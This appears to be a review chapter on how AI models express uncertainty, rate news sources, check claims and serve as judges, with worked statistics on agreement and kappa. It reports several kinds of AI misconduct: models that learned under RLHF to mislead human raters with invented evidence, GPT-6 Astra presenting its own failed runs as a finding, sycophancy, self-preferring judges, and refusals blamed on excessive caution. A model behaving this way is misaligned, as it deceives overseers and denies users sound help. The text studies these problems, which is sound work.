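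*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared the wording of 225 argumentative texts, with 75 by human experts, 75 by human non-experts and 75 by four recent models. It distinguished markers that tie a claim to evidence or limit its strength, such as "some studies suggest" or "may", from "performed hesitancy", its term for phrases that sound uncertain without saying what the uncertainty is about. The models used about 11 such phrases per 100 sentences, while both human groups used about 6. The models also left the question unresolved at the end of 24% of their texts, compared with 3% for the experts and 8% for the non-experts.

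The models produced about 24 useful hedges per 100 sentences, compared with 28 for the experts and 18 for the non-experts. Their excess hedging was in phrases that sound cautious but add no information.

It is unclear how far this reflects models' normal writing. Bakhshi prompted the models to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty, whereas the human texts were published articles written without such instructions. He thinks the prompt reduced performed hesitancy, but the prompt could just as easily have produced it. He also used a language model to label the texts and did not fully check its labels against human ones. Above all, he counted phrases but did not test whether the hedged claims were less likely to be true, so the study can't show that the models were badly calibrated in the statistical sense.

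Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, came closer to comparing what a model registers with what appears in its answer. They gave five leading models questions that the models reliably answered correctly, along with a document supporting a wrong answer. Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. Google's Gemini and two open-weight models mentioned it much more often in their written reasoning, which chat services often hide, than in their answers. Anthropic's Claude showed the opposite pattern. The results show that a model can produce a warning and then leave it out of the answer, but they don't directly measure internal confidence, because the written reasoning is also generated text.

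Responses that mentioned the conflict were also more likely to keep the correct answer. Some responses, especially from Gemini and the Qwen models, pointed out the conflict but still adopted the wrong answer. An editor reading one of these would at least know there was something to check.

### How well people judge their own certainty

People are a poor standard of calibration. In *Knowing with Certainty*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977) asked participants general-knowledge questions and the odds that each of their answers was right. When participants gave odds of 100 to 1, which implies about 99% confidence, they were right about 73% of the time. They trusted these judgements enough to bet money on them. Under the 75% scoring rule, someone with that record would answer with complete confidence and lose slightly on average, since $0.73-3\times0.27=-0.08$.

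Overconfidence also depends on the questions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people were most overconfident on hard questions and somewhat underconfident on easy ones, so a single figure for human calibration would be of little use. The same is true of models, whose confidence can match their accuracy on school science but not on popular myths.

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash and colleagues (2025) asked people and several chatbots to predict their scores before a task and estimate them afterwards. Both tended to be overconfident at first. People adjusted their estimates after the task, but the chatbots often did not. In one task, the version of Gemini they tested identified fewer than one of 20 hand-drawn sketches on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified about 14.

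## How models and people compare at rating news sources and checking claims

Quattrociocchi's argument that models only simulate judgement draws on *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, which reports an experiment he ran with eight colleagues. They asked six models to rate news outlets and compared the ratings with those from NewsGuard, a company whose analysts rate news sites on accuracy, transparency and editorial standards. The models' ratings often matched NewsGuard's, but the study provides much weaker evidence about how the models arrived at them.

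### Six models and 2,286 outlets

The researchers downloaded the homepages of 2,286 English-language outlets and kept mainly the text. NewsGuard rated 1,188 of the outlets reliable and 1,098 unreliable. Each model had to choose one of these two labels without any definition of either. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025.

Each model caught between 85% and 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini rejected 32% of these, and Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35%. The researchers suggest that a homepage doesn't show everything NewsGuard looks at, such as how an outlet corrects its mistakes. A conspiracy site's front page often makes it clear that the site is unreliable, but it may be hard to tell a careful local newspaper from a careless one by the front page alone.

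The models also disagreed about outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as having medium credibility. GPT-4o mini called 75% of them unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash split them more evenly. The models had only two labels to choose from, and neither is clearly wrong for such an outlet.

The models rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable outlets of the centre or left. To make every group count equally, the researchers repeatedly drew 40 outlets at random from each combination of political leaning and reliability. They suggest that extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in the training text, so models confuse legitimate conservative journalism with conspiracy sites that use similar words. This is plausible but untested. If the reliable right-leaning outlets also had lower NewsGuard scores, they would have been harder to classify whatever their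 politics.

### What a web address is enough for

The researchers then gave the models only each outlet's web address. They report the results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. For the label "unreliable", precision is the share of flagged outlets that are unreliable, and recall is the share of unreliable outlets that the model flags.

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

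Suppose a model rates 100 reliable and 100 unreliable outlets, and flags 90 of the unreliable ones and 30 of the reliable as unreliable. Its precision is 90/120, or 0.75, its recall is 0.90, and its F1 is 0.82. In the actual study, a model that flagged every outlet would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.48, giving an F1 of 0.65.

Gemini scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 with the address alone. GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. Most of their success therefore didn't depend on reading the page, probably because they had learned about many of the outlets in training. They may have relied on the same knowledge when they had the page, since a homepage usually contains the outlet's name. Swapping the names on two homepages would show whether the name or the content mattered more, but the researchers did not try this.

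### Fifty people and one Gemini workflow

To compare models with people on the same task, the researchers recruited 50 lay participants, all native Italian speakers. The participants followed the same steps as a group of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash:

- They chose five of six criteria and ranked them by importance.
- They looked at an outlet's homepage and up to two articles.
- They scored the outlet from 1 to 5 on each chosen criterion.
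- They decided whether it was reliable.

Each participant rated six outlets in a session of 15 to 20 minutes. Together, the participants rated 37 Italian outlets, but the comparison with the agents covers only 27 because some sites blocked automated downloads.

The six criteria were factual accuracy, ownership transparency (whether a site discloses who owns and funds it), author accountability, diversity of perspectives, professional writing and manipulative language. Nearly all the participants ranked factual accuracy first, and so did Gemini. Gemini also consistently ranked ownership transparency in its top three, but people rarely chose it and often put it last when they did. People gave more weight than Gemini did to manipulative language and professional writing. Their rankings also varied more, and most criteria were about equally likely to appear at any rank.

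Neither the participants' nor the agents' judgements matched NewsGuard's ratings well. The participants were about as likely to trust an unreliable outlet as a reliable one. The agents rejected every unreliable outlet, but also many of the reliable ones, including 77% of those that people had rated reliable. Their perfect record on unreliable outlets is less impressive than it sounds, because a rater that rejects most outlets will catch nearly all the unreliable ones.

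The agents may have rejected so many outlets partly because they lacked the evidence their criteria called for. *Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers with Large Language Models* (Pratelli, Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) left ownership and funding out of a similar test because article text usually lacks this information. A model and three experts answered questions about 352 Italian news articles. The model agreed well with the experts on the type of news, on whether an article opened with a factual summary, and on whether it attacked a person or group. Agreement was only fair on sensational language and bias. The researchers had refined their prompts to bring the model's answers closer to the experts', so a less carefully tuned prompt would probably produce less agreement.

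### How much the study shows about process

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* concludes that models rely on associations between words, whereas people reason about content and context. The evidence about the models comes largely from keywords they listed with each rating: words to justify it, words from the page that had determined it, and words that summarized the page. The models listed terms such as "local news" for reliable outlets, and "conspiracy" and "bias" for unreliable ones. They picked words such as "trump" and "deep state" from the pages of unreliable outlets. The summary words were similar for both groups of outlets, which suggests that the models responded more to how outlets covered a subject than to the subject itself.

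These keywords are a poor guide to how the models reached their ratings. In an earlier version of the study, *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), researchers prompted the models to give the rating first and the keywords afterwards. If a model followed this order, its keywords could not have influenced its rating. The keywords may still describe what influenced the rating, but an expert explaining a low rating would also write "conspiracy" and "bias". Researchers could learn more by deleting a phrase such as "deep state" from a page and checking whether the rating changed.

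There is even less evidence about how people reasoned. The participants chose their criteria before seeing any outlets, and their scores do not show how they judged each one. The paper interprets people's choice to rank factual accuracy first as likely "deliberative reasoning", but attributes the same choice by Gemini to learned word patterns. It bases its interpretation of the human choices on earlier psychological research. The participants' verdicts were unrelated to NewsGuard's ratings, so they give little sign of careful reasoning about accuracy.

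The ownership result also doesn't fit the conclusion well. Wineburg and McGrew's fact checkers succeeded by finding out who was behind a website, and the paper acknowledges that Gemini's ranking resembles professional practice. Gemini could have learned to recommend this check without being able to do it. But the people who gave more weight to polished writing relied on the kind of surface cue that models use, according to the theory.

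Quattrociocchi's article in Scientific American makes the contrast between people and models sharper than the paper does.

| | *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* | Scientific American |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared with the 50 people | Agents built on one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Six models |
| What they judged | News outlets | News sources, later called headlines |
| Evidence of how people decided | Ranked criteria and scores from 1 to 5 | Justifications that drew on facts, past events and experience |

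The most serious difference is that the article uses people's justifications to show that they reasoned differently from the models, but the paper reports no written justifications from people.

The article also says that people faced with a questionable headline normally compare it with what they know, consider the outlet's record, and ask whether the events could have happened. It says models "cannot carry out these steps". Yet a model that rates an outlet from its web address seems to use the outlet's record, or at least what people have written about it.

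### When recalling a reputation is a defect

An outlet's reputation sums up many earlier judgements, so someone who sees that a story comes from Reuters doesn't need to study the writing. Reputation can also be better evidence than a homepage, because a dishonest owner can copy the look of a reliable site. Relying on reputation becomes a problem when the outlet has changed, when its reputation is undeserved, or when a model confuses the outlet with another.

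Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, tested recall alone. They gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked them to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or to answer −1 if they had no information about it. They compared the scores with a combined set of expert ratings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two raters rank the sites in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

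On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the models' ratings correlated more strongly with each other (0.79 on average) than with the experts' ratings (0.50). Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarize descriptions of the outlets from their training text, much of which the models probably share. If so, getting the same rating from ChatGPT and Gemini is weaker confirmation than a reader might think. Seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning outlets relative to the experts' ratings.

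Larger models more often declined to rate a site, especially an unpopular one, while smaller models made more mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's, which is aldf.org. Some models rated sites they had failed to identify. Prama and Islam, in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, found the same difference between larger and smaller models in tests on the country's 20 most popular outlets.

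A larger model would therefore be more likely to decline to rate the Tarn Valley Ledger, which is the right response if it knows nothing about the site. A smaller model might instead rate another news source with "Ledger" in its name.

A model with a search tool could look the site up, but it doesn't always. In a small test by Loru and colleagues, agents with web search rated 71 outlets. The Gemini agent ran searches for only 23% of them, and the GPT agent for 20%. The test is weak evidence about whether the agents could have worked like professional fact checkers. The researchers told them to use search mainly as a fallback and not to look for human ratings or opinions of the outlet, which are much of what a fact checker would want to find.

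### Checking individual claims

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 individual claims. The American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already given each claim one of six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored the models by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the separate labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

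Standard models working from memory scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Random guessing among six equally common labels would score about 0.17. Models trained to reason did little better, and web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's own articles were online. These scores are low, but the scoring is strict, since a model that answers "Mostly True" when PolitiFact's rating is "Half True" is counted as wrong.

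Scores rose sharply when the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, with GPT-4o reaching 0.90. However, each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could do well by finding the summary that matched the claim and copying the verdict. The result shows that models can apply an existing fact-check, which is useful when a false claim is repeated, but not that they can check a new claim.

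Newer models have been tested on simpler scales. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini to score 2,159 PolitiFact claims for how misleading they were, and treated scores above 0.86 as "false". The model identified 92% of the false or mostly false claims, but only 52% of the true or mostly true ones.

That is about 89% of all claims. Calling every claim false would have scored 91%, because PolitiFact mostly checks doubtful claims and only 201 of these were true or mostly true. Macro F1 is a fairer measure, at 0.70 for the model and 0.48 for calling everything false. A higher cut-off would have cleared more true claims but missed more false ones. Still, the model rated even fully true claims too harshly, with an average score of 0.66, just as the older models rated reliable outlets too harshly.

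When given good evidence, recent models seldom endorse a falsehood. *LiveFact* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 1,390 false claims, along with evidence that explicitly contradicted them. The model labelled 83% of the claims fake and only three real. Most of its other errors were refusals to choose either label, which the researchers attributed to excessive caution about sensitive news. For most users, a needless refusal does less harm than a false endorsement. But these figures cover only false claims, so they don't measure how often GPT-5.2 would fail to label true ones real.

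### Right verdicts for different reasons

Some misleading claims cite a real study but misreport it, for example by applying a result from a few patients to everyone. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) tested three models on 84 such claims about science and compared the models' reasons with those in published expert reviews.

The verdicts depended heavily on the instructions. With the full study in the prompt, GPT-5 called 33% of the claims incorrect after short instructions and 75% after detailed ones. The small open model Qwen3-32B reached 77% in its best setting, while Claude Opus 4.7 reached only 45%. With the detailed instructions, Claude gave the same verdict every time the researchers repeated a question, even though most of its verdicts were wrong. All 84 claims were misleading, so the test didn't measure whether the models would also reject accurate claims.

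To compare reasons, Ghafoor and colleagues took explanations that had reached the right verdict and split them into separate arguments, each linking the study's findings to a specific fallacy in the claim. Of GPT-5's 158 arguments, only 19% matched the expert review, but 82% were acceptable when the researchers also counted other arguments that were grounded in the study, relevant to the claim and sufficient for the verdict.

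This matters to the dispute about process because it shows that a model can reason differently from an expert without reasoning badly. The 82% figure is less reliable than it looks, since the three models being tested also judged whether the arguments were relevant and sufficient. Each claim also had only one expert review, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have given the same reasons. A model's written argument may not reflect how it reached its verdict, though readers can still check the argument against the study.

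### Asking a chatbot on X

Many people on X now ask for fact-checks publicly by tagging a chatbot under a post. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True*, collected 1.67 million English-language requests to X's chatbot Grok and its rival Perplexity between February and September 2025. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time, so even a very good checker could not be expected to agree with all of them.

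Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through its API did better than the Grok bot on X, and their rate was not statistically significantly different from the fact-checkers' own. How a company sets up a model can therefore matter as much as which model it uses. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the claim true and the other called it false.

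Breaking news is harder to check. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined Grok's answers during the first days of that conflict in June 2025. Al-Monitor (2025) reported that Grok gave the location of an airport shown in an AI-generated video as Beirut, Gaza and Tehran in different answers. NewsGuard asked 11 leading chatbots about a false story that China had sent military cargo planes to Iran, six days after the story appeared, and six repeated it as fact. Perplexity's account on X cited "multiple credible reports".

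Current models are much more capable than those of June 2025, but early in a crisis their search tools may still find few reliable reports because few have been published.

### AI-written notes

Community Notes on X are short corrections that appear under misleading posts. Volunteers propose and rate the notes, and an algorithm displays those that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful. Since September 2025, outside developers have also been able to submit notes written by AI, but human raters still decide which ones appear.

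Li and Bakker (2026) ran such a writer for three months in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. Grok searched for evidence, and GPT-5 mini decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The system wrote no note for about 29% of the posts because they didn't seem misleading, and for about another 7% because it lacked evidence. It published 1,614 notes, which the researchers compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

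Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. The advantage was smaller among raters nearer either political extreme, and it shrank faster on the right. It was larger for health claims and conspiracy theories, which have plenty of authoritative sources, and small or absent for posts about AI-generated images and video. The AI notes also cited somewhat better sources, according to Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings.

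Raters who had reservations about a note marked AI and human notes "incorrect" about equally often (24% and 23% of cases), but they marked AI notes as unnecessary more often (37% compared with 26%). The AI system had often mistaken a joke, satire or a personal opinion for a factual claim, so a note could be accurate but unnecessary. A test made up only of factual claims would not reveal this error.

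AI writers have since taken over much of the note-writing. They wrote an average of 11% of helpful notes in December 2025 and about 18% in early January, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. By June 2026, a single system built by the company that runs Community Notes was writing 52% of helpful notes, its developers report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). But on 30% of the posts with a helpful note, no AI system had proposed one.

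Miller and colleagues trained their note-writing model on records of which notes people had found helpful. A second model predicts whether raters will like a draft, and a third deletes notes that are doing badly. These steps make the system very good at producing notes that people approve of, and those notes may well be accurate, since raters with opposing politics are unlikely to share blind spots. The developers cite a 2024 study that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. However, that study came out before AI systems could submit notes, and the developers do not report a similar check of their own system's notes.

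## What agreement with human judges shows

Readers with opposing politics could all find an AI-written note helpful and still share a mistake. The same problem arises whenever researchers score a model by how often its verdicts match people's, because the model and the people could both be wrong. A short calculation shows how uncertain a model's accuracy remains even when its agreement rate is high.

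### How accurate a model with 85% agreement can be

Suppose a group of readers and a model each label 100 stories from the Tarn Valley Ledger as true or false. The readers label 80 correctly, and the model agrees with them on 85.

Let $h$ be the share of questions the humans get right, $a$ the share on which the model agrees with them, and $x$ the share that both get right. With only two possible answers, they are either both right or both wrong when they agree, and exactly one of them is right when they disagree. Both are therefore wrong on a share $a-x$. The humans are wrong on $1-h$ in total, so the model alone is right on $(1-h)-(a-x)$. Adding the questions that both get right gives the model's accuracy, $m$:

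$$m=x+(1-h)-(a-x)=1-h-a+2x$$

The share that both get right cannot be larger than $h$ or $a$. It also cannot be smaller than zero or $h+a-1$, because the errors they share cannot exceed the humans' total errors. Putting these limits into the equation gives

$$|h+a-1|\;\le\; m\;\le\; 1-|h-a|$$

For the Ledger stories, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 65% to 95%. The table shows the two extremes.

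| Stories out of 100 | Model is 95% accurate | Model is 65% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80 | 65 |
| Only the readers right | 0 | 15 |
| Only the model right | 15 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 20 |

A model that made no mistakes would agree with these readers on 80 stories. A model that agreed with them on 85 would have to share at least five of their errors. If a developer trained a model to agree with them on all 100, its accuracy would be 80%.

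The range is much narrower when the human judges are accurate. If they are right 98% of the time and the model agrees with them 95% of the time, its accuracy is between 93% and 97%.

### Agreement by chance

Two raters can also agree often without knowing anything. If each ignores the stories and says "true" at random 90% of the time, both say "true" on 81% of stories and both say "false" on 1%, so they agree on 82%.

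Cohen's kappa is a common way to correct for this. It compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, which depends on how often each rater uses each answer:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. If both raters say "true" 90% of the time, chance agreement is 82%, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of only $0.03/0.18\approx0.17$. If they both say "true" half the time, chance agreement is 50% and the same 85% gives a kappa of 0.70. Kappa does not correct for shared mistakes. A model that copied all the readers' answers, including the 20 wrong ones, would have a kappa of 1.

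A high agreement rate is especially misleading when the cases that matter are rare. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) studied BLiMP, a grammar test made up of sentence pairs in which one sentence is labelled as more acceptable. About 20 people had judged each of 348 pairs, and for 19 pairs, no more than half of the judges agreed with the label. Tang and Qu tested whether models could replace people in finding such bad labels.

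When three recent models chose the better sentence in each pair, they agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than panels of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the bad labels, while a single person caught 47%. A program that always accepted the label would have agreed with the majority about 95% of the time and caught no bad labels. One bad label the models accepted marks "James is pleasant to flee from" as better than "James is apt to flee from", though the human judges had split evenly on that pair.

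People weren't especially good at the task either. Only 16% of the pairs that a single person flagged had bad labels, though the estimates are imprecise because there were only 19 bad labels. Still, anyone who saw only the agreement rates would have picked the models over the five-person panel.

### Language models as judges

Developers need to compare far more outputs than people can read, so they often use LLM judges and report how well these judges agree with humans. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) was an influential early example. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons between chatbot answers, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%.

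The agreement rates don't prove that GPT-4 was as good a judge as the experts, though it may have been. If each comparison had a correct answer and the experts made independent errors, 81% agreement would mean that each expert was right about 89% of the time. GPT-4's accuracy could then be anywhere from about 74% to 96%. Many of these comparisons were also partly a matter of taste, so "accuracy" may not have a clear meaning for them.

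Zheng and colleagues also found that the language models' verdicts depended on features that should not matter. With the standard prompt, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time when they swapped the order of the two answers. To test the effect of length, they padded answers with a reworded copy of a list the answers already contained. GPT-4 preferred the padded answer in 9% of cases, and GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model did so in 91%. GPT-4 and Claude also seemed to favour their own answers, although there was too little data to rule out that those answers were better.

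These models are long out of date. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, first reported by Nature, that tested 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 for 50 traits that researchers had reported in earlier ones. Nearly half of the traits had mostly disappeared, but three had become stronger, including models' preference for their own texts over texts by people and other models.

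A model that prefers its own text may have written the better text, so researchers need a separate measure of quality to show bias. One such measure is the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met that standard. A model that preferred its own output on one of these tasks to an employee's acceptable work would therefore be wrong. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low in an experiment, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A judge that missed the same error would probably give that report too high a mark.

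Self-preference is hard to rule out when a model judges a contest it has entered. Inc. Russia reported on a Carnegie Mellon study in which nine AI systems worked on 15 open scientific problems and GPT-6 Astra judged the resulting 135 papers. GPT-6 Astra's own entries did best, with 11 papers free of violations, compared with six for the runner-up. Scientists agreed with its verdicts on research direction in every case, but with its verdicts on scientific quality in only about two thirds of cases. GPT-6 Astra may well have been the strongest system, but the result would have been more convincing with a judge from another company.

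Order effects may persist, but they are easier to control, since a tester can run each comparison in both orders and discard verdicts that change. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) put 100 either-or questions to seven models. Even the most consistent, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed its answer on 25 of them when they repeated the question or reworded it without changing the decision, such as by swapping the options. Order alone could account for far fewer of those changes.

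### Whether a model can replace a human judge

A model's rate of agreement with human judges is hard to interpret without knowing how well a person would have done. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that compares the model with a person directly. The test needs at least three people who have judged the same 50 to 100 items.

Suppose three editors and a model each mark 100 summaries as good or bad. The tester sets one editor aside and checks, for each summary, whether her mark or the model's is closer to the other two editors' marks. Ties count for both. If the model is at least as close on 80 summaries and she is at least as close on 85, the model is five points behind. The tester uses a statistical test to check whether the true gap is reliably smaller than a set allowance. The tester repeats this for the other two editors,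 and the model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the editors.

The allowance reflects the higher cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues set it at 10 points for crowd workers, 15 for trained annotators and 20 for experts. A model can therefore pass even if it matches the group somewhat less well than an expert does.

They tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of these, at least one model passed with some style of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the source of Zheng and colleagues' 85% figure. This dataset had only about two expert judgements per item, so the failure may reflect a shortage of data more than bad judging. Still, it shows that a high agreement rate isn't enough to justify replacing human judges with a model.

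Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for questions with fixed answers, a model that copies the majority vote gets a perfect score on the measure they use to compare judges. If four of five editors miss an invented quotation in a summary, a model that catches it scores lower on that summary than each of the four. This is reasonable for a test designed for tasks without an answer key, but it means the test measures whether a model can stand in for the group, even when the group is wrong.

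*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the approach to the many projects in which different people judge different items. The test repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and compares agreement before and after the swap. The model passes if it is statistically clear that the swap increases disagreement by no more than about 10%.

With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised this to 47%. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt. With the standard prompt, every model passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, even though people agreed very closely with each other on it.

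At the other extreme, passing the test means little if people hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once chance-corrected human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2.

People may also seem to disagree because more than one answer is acceptable. Suppose two editors both think a summary deserves either 3 or 4 out of 5. If the form accepts only one number, one may enter 3 and the other 4. If they were asked to mark every score they would accept, their answers would match. A model could match their single scores by learning which number people tend to enter when they are torn, without being any better at recognising which scores are acceptable. According to *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), this can change which judge looks best. The judge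 selected by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several correct ratings.

### When models make the same mistakes

A developer who distrusts a single LLM judge might use three and take the majority verdict. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time, since $0.8^3+3\times0.8^2\times0.2=0.896$. If all three make the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

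*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models that picked among the three wrong ones at random would match a third of the time. The paper finds that models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so when the models are individually accurate or share a developer or base architecture. Better models may therefore be less useful as checks on each other than their accuracy suggests. Part of the correlation could come from the questions, because some wrong answers are closer to the truth, and any capable model or well-read person is more likely to pick those.

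Tang and Qu's panel of three models from different companies caught 11% of the bad labels in BLiMP, and two of the three models each caught more on their own.

They also looked at the opposite mistake, in which a model rejects a label that people support. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash separately rate each sentence in BLiMP and in a larger Quebec French test, then gave the tests to ten smaller models. Among the pairs that people supported, the smaller models' accuracy was 18.9 percentage points lower on those Gemini had flagged than on those it had accepted.

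Some of this is due to difficulty, because people also disagree more about hard sentences. Pairs that a single person flagged were 13.7 points harder for the models. But the gap was larger for Gemini and for all the other model-based checks Tang and Qu had planned in advance, and they found a similar pattern when they repeated the study in Dutch.

Removing the pairs Gemini flagged raised the smaller models' scores by 5.6 points more than removing the same number at random. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so the remaining pairs would work almost as well for choosing between them. But the scores would overstate how well the models understand grammar, because many of the pairs that showed their weaknesses would be gone.

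### Training a model to win approval

So far, the human judges have only evaluated the model. When developers use the judges' approval as a reward in training, the judges' mistakes also change the model.

Suppose a model is right half the time, and people approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. They approve 60% of its answers overall. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that people approve 60% of those too, overall approval rises to 70% while accuracy stays at 50%. In general, with accuracy $m$ and approval rates $s$ for right answers and $f$ for wrong ones,

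$$\text{approval}=ms+(1-m)f$$

Training can raise this number by improving $m$, which is what developers want, or by raising $f$. The reward is the same.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reports the second outcome. People had a few minutes per item to judge models' solutions to programming problems and answers to questions about long passages. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made the models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 18.3% on the programs and 24.1% on the passages. Some of the faulty programs passed the simple checks that people ran but were harder to read. The models supported some of their wrong answers about the passages with selective or invented evidence.

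The models were small and the judges had limited time, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings. But the time limit is realistic, because few people who rate a chatbot's answer spend half an hour checking it.

A similar problem appeared in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. Users in the trial had liked the new version, while some expert testers thought its behaviour seemed slightly off. The problem has not faded with newer models, since readiness to approve of users' preferences was another of the three traits that had grown stronger in the retest that UA.News describes.

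Training against an LLM judge carries the same risk. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of ordinary answers still rates some wrong answers highly, and training makes a model more likely to produce them. The 90% was measured before this training, so developers need to measure agreement again on the trained model's output. The people they compare the judge with also need enough time to notice the errors it missed.

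### Testing a recommendation that has no answer key

For questions with no agreed answer to score against, Vardi and Sedoc propose judging a model's recommendation by whether it survives changes to the question. They use "epistemic warrant" in a narrower sense than usual, to mean the range of situations in which a recommendation is supported. They can't observe this range directly, so they estimate it with a "reliance certificate" based on four tiers of tests.

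One of their examples is whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. Suppose a model recommends the laptop.

- Tier 0 repeats the question unchanged, ten times in their study, to see whether the model keeps choosing the laptop.
- Tier 1 changes the wording but keeps the decision the same, for instance by putting the tablet first or asking which device is worse.
- Tier 2 narrows the question, for instance to engineering students or art students.
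- Tier 3 moves beyond it, for instance to high-school students or to adults in general.

A recommendation fails a tier if the model changes its preference even once. A recommendation that fails tier 0 or 1 gets "No Warrant", one that first fails at tier 2 gets "Conditional Warrant", and one that fails only at tier 3 gets "Basic Warrant". One that passes every tier gets "Strong Warrant". For example, if the model recommends a laptop but switches to the tablet for art students, the laptop recommendation is conditional, and the user knows to ask what the student will be studying.

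Models varied widely on the 100 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol got Strong Warrant on 36 and No Warrant on 25, while the small Llama 3.1 8B got No Warrant on 81. The certificate also provided information that the models' stated confidence did not. Two models reported 100% confidence in their recommendations on whether a musician is better off selling 100 tickets in a 100-seat venue or 750 in a 1,000-seat one, but those recommendations failed both of the lowest tiers. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 45% confident about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but its answer passed every test.

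To test whether the four categories are meaningful, Vardi and Sedoc used 40 further questions whose categories experts had assigned in advance or checked. Five of six models gave higher categories, on average, to the questions that were supposed to have them. The rate of exact matches ranged from 30% to 60%. Where the experts had also named a preferred option, the models chose it every time their recommendation received a category above No Warrant. This last result is encouraging, but it covers at most 30 questions per model.

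Vardi and Sedoc also checked the certificates against human consensus. About 20 people answered each of the original 100 questions, and consensus was measured by how lopsided the vote was. If 16 people chose the laptop and four the tablet, consensus would be $(16-4)/20=0.6$. Stronger certificates went with greater consensus for six of the seven models, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.59. Most of the correlation came from the lower tiers, and tier 3 added little.

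This check has the same weakness as other measures based on agreement, since a popular misconception can produce both a lopsided vote and a stable answer. It also ignores whether the model chose the option most people preferred. If 16 of 20 people preferred the laptop, a model that consistently recommended the tablet would support the certificate as much as one that consistently recommended the laptop.

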